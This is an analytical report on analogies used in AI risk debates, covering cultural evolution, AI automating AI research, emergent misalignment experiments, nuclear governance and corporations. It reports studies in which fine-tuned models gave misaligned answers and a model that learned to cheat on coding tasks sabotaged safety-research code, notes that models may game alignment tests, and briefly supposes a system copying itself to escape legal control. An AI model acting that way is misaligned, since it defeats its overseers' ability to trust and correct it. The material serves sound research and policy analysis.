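The researcher Jan Kulveit disputes this premise in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, pointing out that animals pass on plenty without genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In two regions of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action, which could support a great deal of learning by imitation. If passing on knowledge was so valuable and animals already had the means, it is odd that so much of the benefit was left for humans.

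Kulveit suggests that culture, besides passing on more knowledge, may have started a second evolutionary search across many brains at once, which found fire, symbolic language and the division of labor. A small discovery could have started this search abruptly, even if the capacity to pass on knowledge had grown gradually. One commenter replied that imitation can't transmit general knowledge without symbolic language. Kulveit answered that language is the sort of invention that could produce a sudden change.

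Kulveit's reply shows that Pope was too confident about what caused the jump in human capabilities, but it doesn't restore Soares's prediction. If we don't know which relation produced that jump, we can't check whether AI development has it too. Kulveit says that our ignorance about culture mostly implies ignorance about AI.

He also noticed that AI systems do lose what they learn in a chat. If you explained something new to GPT-4, it couldn't use that information in a new chat. The end of a chat thus resembles the death of an animal in Pope's calculation, and a system that kept and combined what it learned in millions of chats would resemble a culture. Pope's account of training may be right without covering this loss, which happens after training.

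The other half of Soares's prediction, that alignment will fail when abilities suddenly increase, needs its own evidence. Pope listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent technical advances, and expected no serious conflict between any of the techniques and any of the advances. That is mildly encouraging, but all eleven advances involved systems of roughly similar ability, and Soares's prediction is about far more capable systems.

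### AI systems that do AI research

Pope did think fast progress was possible by other routes. One was that AI systems would contribute to AI research, with progress accelerating sharply around the time they contributed more than humans did. He expected this to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study along the way. Humans have never been able to redesign their own brains, so we can learn little about this route from evolution.

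This route is now partly open. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published figures about its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. The estimate comes from about 15,000 sampled tasks, which Claude models investigated and graded. It measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the research went.

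METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on July 15. METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI systems, agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. So people can now argue for fast progress without relying on an analogy to early humans.

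### Evidence from AI systems about goals

Researchers can also test directly whether training produces unexpected goals or behavior. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. They called this effect emergent misalignment. It disappeared when the training examples contained the same code but the users had asked for insecure code for a security class.

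Edward Turner and colleagues later trained models on harmful advice, such as bad medical advice, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They found the effect even in a model with only half a billion parameters. Researchers at Anthropic found something similar in more realistic training. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials when they asked it to help with safety research.

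This is better evidence for the premise about unpredictability than sucralose is, because it comes from AI training, the target of the analogy. It also gives MacAskill's side some support, because OpenAI researchers largely reversed the effect by training on a few hundred harmless examples. But they knew what was wrong with the model, and an unwanted goal that no test reveals would be harder to correct. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training has only taught it to game the test.

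In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models. One limitation it lists is that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which is close to what Soares predicts. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), they questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk is low. If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are still limited, this conclusion will become less reassuring as the models improve.

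## Nuclear weapons and corporations as analogies for AI

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are mostly about what governments should do, while comparisons with corporations are about whether people can live safely alongside powerful systems that pursue their own goals.

### One name for several analogies

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the peace researcher Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI policy from nuclear history. She sorted them into four groups by the problem they address, and the works in each group compare AI with something different. Hatz doesn't use Gentner's terms, so the last column of the table is this report's reconstruction.

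| Problem | What the works compare AI with | What must also be true of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development | The Manhattan Project and the scientists who gave early warnings | Secrets leak, so rivals stay close behind |
| Rivalry between states | The Cold War standoff | Each side can make a credible threat |
| International agreements | The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites | Inspectors can detect violations |
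| Safety rules at home | The regulation of nuclear power plants | Operators can show in advance that a risk is below an agreed limit |

One of these can hold without the others. A government might get good safety evidence from its own AI companies, for example, and still have no way to detect a secret project abroad.

People often justify the comparison by saying that both technologies are powerful and have civilian and military uses. These shared attributes don't support any particular policy. Aircraft and the internet have them too, and governments don't control either the way they control plutonium. A phrase such as "a Manhattan Project for AI" may still influence readers, much as the mention of Churchill Hall seems to have influenced the students in Gilovich's study.

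### Chips as fissile material

Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are hard to make, so governments that keep track of them can limit who gets a bomb. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) suggests tracking advanced AI chips in a similar way. Enrichment turns processed ore into low- or high-enriched uranium, much as training uses chips to produce a model below or above some level of ability. Every stage of both processes is slow, difficult and expensive, and inspectors could monitor it.

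Sastry and colleagues admit that the objects don't quite correspond. Uranium is the material an enrichment plant processes, whereas chips do the processing and the material is data. A chip therefore corresponds better to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data center to an enrichment plant. The proposal still works after this correction because nuclear inspectors already pay close attention to enrichment capacity, which determines how quickly a country could produce enough uranium for a bomb.

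Some differences between the two supply chains make chips easier to control. Each dual-use good on the international list of controlled nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while only one company carries out some of the steps in making advanced chips. But chips aren't radioactive, so border guards would find them harder to detect.

A more serious problem is that weights can be copied, so "no input, no output" is true of every bomb but only of the first copy of a model. A country with the design for a bomb still needs fissile material for every bomb it builds. An AI developer needs a huge number of chips to train a model once, but anyone who then gets hold of the weights can copy them almost for free and run the model on far fewer chips.

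Several companies publish the weights of strong models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared these "open-weight" models with the best closed models available to the public. On December 3, the score of the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was one that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model was 177 days behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap in cybersecurity.

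These figures can't show how large the gap would be without controls on chips, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. But they suggest that an ability only a few companies can afford to train may be free to download within months. Running many copies would still require many chips, so chip controls could restrict large-scale use for longer.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that developers can use the computing power they need remotely. A country that has uranium enriched abroad must still ship it home, but a company can train a model in a foreign data center and download the result. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced chips that will go into data centers providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The US export-control agency says the rule is meant to stop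 companies from getting around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

The same rule abolishes the export-control category for model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government created that category in a January 2025 regulation, then announced four months later that it wouldn't enforce the regulation. So the United States has tightened control of chips, where the nuclear analogy is strongest, and dropped a control on weights, where the analogy is weakest.

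### Mutual assured destruction and sabotage

Under mutual assured destruction, each nuclear power refrains from attacking because its rival could still destroy it in return. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a similar threat already restrains AI projects. If one country comes close to building superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), its rivals will fear that it will either dominate them or lose control of the system. So they will sabotage the project, first through spying and secret tampering, then through open cyberattacks, and as a last resort with missiles. A country that expects this has less reason to try to build superintelligence.

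Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The last column of the table includes points that critics have made.

| Mutual assured destruction | MAIM | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack | An attempt to reach superintelligence first | An attack is unmistakable, but AI progress can be gradual |
| Warning of incoming missiles | Spying on AI projects | A country might hide its project, or rivals might misjudge it |
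| Retaliation after the attack | Sabotage before the project succeeds | Saboteurs have to act on a prediction |
| Destruction of the attacker | Loss of the project | The penalty is much smaller |

The last difference is probably the most damaging. Nuclear retaliation deters because an attacker would lose far more than it could gain. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND objected that a country that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue.

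Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a determined country would have to spend heavily on protecting its project. Increasingly severe sabotage would slow the project down, and if the country continued anyway, its rivals would know its intentions. They add that MAIM only needs to work for some years, until countries can verify what the others are doing.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence effective. They conclude that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, a clear view of the threat, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They consider the other three doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja seem right to reply that MAIM doesn't require certainty about who attacked, because a country that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back no matter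 who might carry it out.

Their answer about the red line is less convincing. They propose drawing it at fully autonomous AI research, and argue that a somewhat vague line can still deter. For example, no one has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid, even though the United States hasn't specified exactly which attacks would lead it to retaliate with nuclear weapons. But AI companies are automating their research gradually, as Anthropic's figures for Claude suggest, and a rival government would struggle to decide when to act.

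Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM is preemption rather than retaliation, and describe the parallel with nuclear deterrence as "pedagogical". If so, sabotage of nuclear programs is a closer base than deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's program and later cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. These cases are also poor precedents for a mutual standoff, because the saboteurs had little reason to fear sabotage in return. The paper says that a stable standoff would require each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects.

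The Cold War has also inspired opposite advice about defenses. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defenses, which kept both vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude by analogy that countries should agree not to fortify their data centers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also takes the nuclear rivalry as a model but recommends making AI more resilient.

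Both can find support in the same history, because the superpowers left their cities exposed while protecting their missiles in silos and submarines. Fortifying data centers is dangerous if they correspond to cities, but may keep the peace if they correspond to missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a separate concern about fortification, arguing that if AI projects became very resistant to other kinds of sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on threats of missile attack and become dangerously unstable.

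### The Baruch Plan as a warning

Hatz thinks critics who list such differences overlook much of what the nuclear comparison is for. She says it gives researchers a vocabulary for discussing rivalry, makes ambitious proposals respectable, and shows which past mistakes to avoid. Her main example is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. It would have given an international organization control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will see an AI plan the same way if it locks in one country's lead.

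Hatz thinks differences can make a comparison more useful. Most of the useful ones are alignable differences. For instance, an inspector of AI projects would have the same role as a nuclear inspector but couldn't look for radioactivity, which is one reason some researchers want to count chips instead. The United States was the only country with the bomb in 1946, while the leading AI countries seem to be months apart, which raises the question of whether a smaller lead would make a shared plan easier to accept.

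Hatz is right that a vocabulary or a bold proposal can be useful even if AI has little in common with a bomb. But a warning that "it failed then, so it will fail now" is a candidate inference, and it depends on whether the cause of the first failure also applies to AI. The warning from the Baruch Plan holds up fairly well because the plan failed over distrust of a rival's lead, which doesn't depend on how the technology works.

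### Corporations that pursue their own ends

In a 2017 talk, the science fiction writer Charles Stross described corporations as old, slow AIs that pursue profit above everything else. Also in 2017, the writer Ted Chiang compared corporations to an imagined AI that destroys civilization to grow more strawberries. He concluded that technology executives who feared such an AI were really describing their own kind of capitalism. In a later interview, Cotra made the narrower point that corporations consist of people but often pursue something other than a simple average of what those people want.

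In Cotra's comparison, the corporation corresponds to an AI system and its employees to the system's parts. But the parameters of a single network have no goals of their own that could conflict with the system's. Employees correspond better to the members of a large team of AI agents. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly compare controlling AI systems that design their successors to steering a large institution that can drift from its mission. They infer that control has to be continuous, since no single fix would last. The comparison gives developers a reason to monitor a whole team of agents even if each agent seems well behaved, but it doesn't show how harmful the drift would be.

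The AI researcher Katja Grace used corporations to reach a more reassuring conclusion in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). In outline, the basic argument for catastrophe is that advanced AI systems will pursue goals, their goals will differ from ours, and they will be capable enough to achieve them. Grace applied the same argument to corporations. They pursue goals, profit isn't the same as human welfare, and a large company can do things that no individual can. If the argument worked, corporations should have destroyed us by now, but they haven't.

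Grace anticipated the reply that corporations are safer because they consist of people, aren't clever enough, or don't act as a single agent. She wrote that, if so, the argument for catastrophe needs to include those points. She was using the analogy to look for a missing premise, so corporations had to resemble AI only in fitting the argument's existing premises.

Yudkowsky responds to this kind of comparison by arguing that corporations are not superintelligent. Thousands of employees can divide up a task, but a human still has to think of each difficult step. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-ranked chess player, won a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves.

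This is a good reason to doubt that we can learn much about superintelligence from corporations. It also supplies the kind of premise Grace asked for, which is that AI systems will be far more intelligent than any organization of people. Cotra's comparison still holds, because a system doesn't have to be superintelligent to pursue something its members don't want.

### What restrains corporations

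Corporations with fewer restraints have done far more harm. The East India Company had a legal monopoly on British trade with Asia, and its officials in India were months by sea from the courts in London. By the early 1800s it had a private army larger than Britain's own and ruled much of India. The restraints on corporations may be part of the reason they haven't destroyed us, and AI systems may not have the same restraints.

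A corporation depends on its staff, who can refuse an order, resign or go to the press. Developers train AI systems to refuse some requests too, but copies of one model don't make independent judgments. If one copy complies with a harmful request, the others probably will as well. Corporations also lose some of this restraint when they replace employees with AI, which changes the base of the analogy.

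Courts can fine a company, seize its assets or send its directors to prison. An AI system has no assets or directors, so the law has to work through its developers and users. That can be effective when a company runs the system on its own computers. It would be much less effective against a system that had copied itself to other data centers, or against a downloaded model whose user nobody can identify.

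Large companies are also slow. Employees have to hold meetings, settle disagreements and train newcomers, which gives regulators and journalists time to notice what is happening. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. The copies wouldn't need training and might have fewer conflicting interests, although they would still have to wait for experiments and share a limited supply of chips. Slowness is therefore likely to become a weaker restraint well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

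Competition limits how much power any one company gets, because customers and employees can go elsewhere. It does less to protect outsiders, as when competing factories pollute the same river. Competition can also push companies and armies to hand decisions to AI for fear of falling behind. AI companies seem to limit one another's power for now, since Raschka found competing models only about three months behind the best. But Hendrycks and Khoja argue that fully automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and rivals could then do little to restrain the leader.
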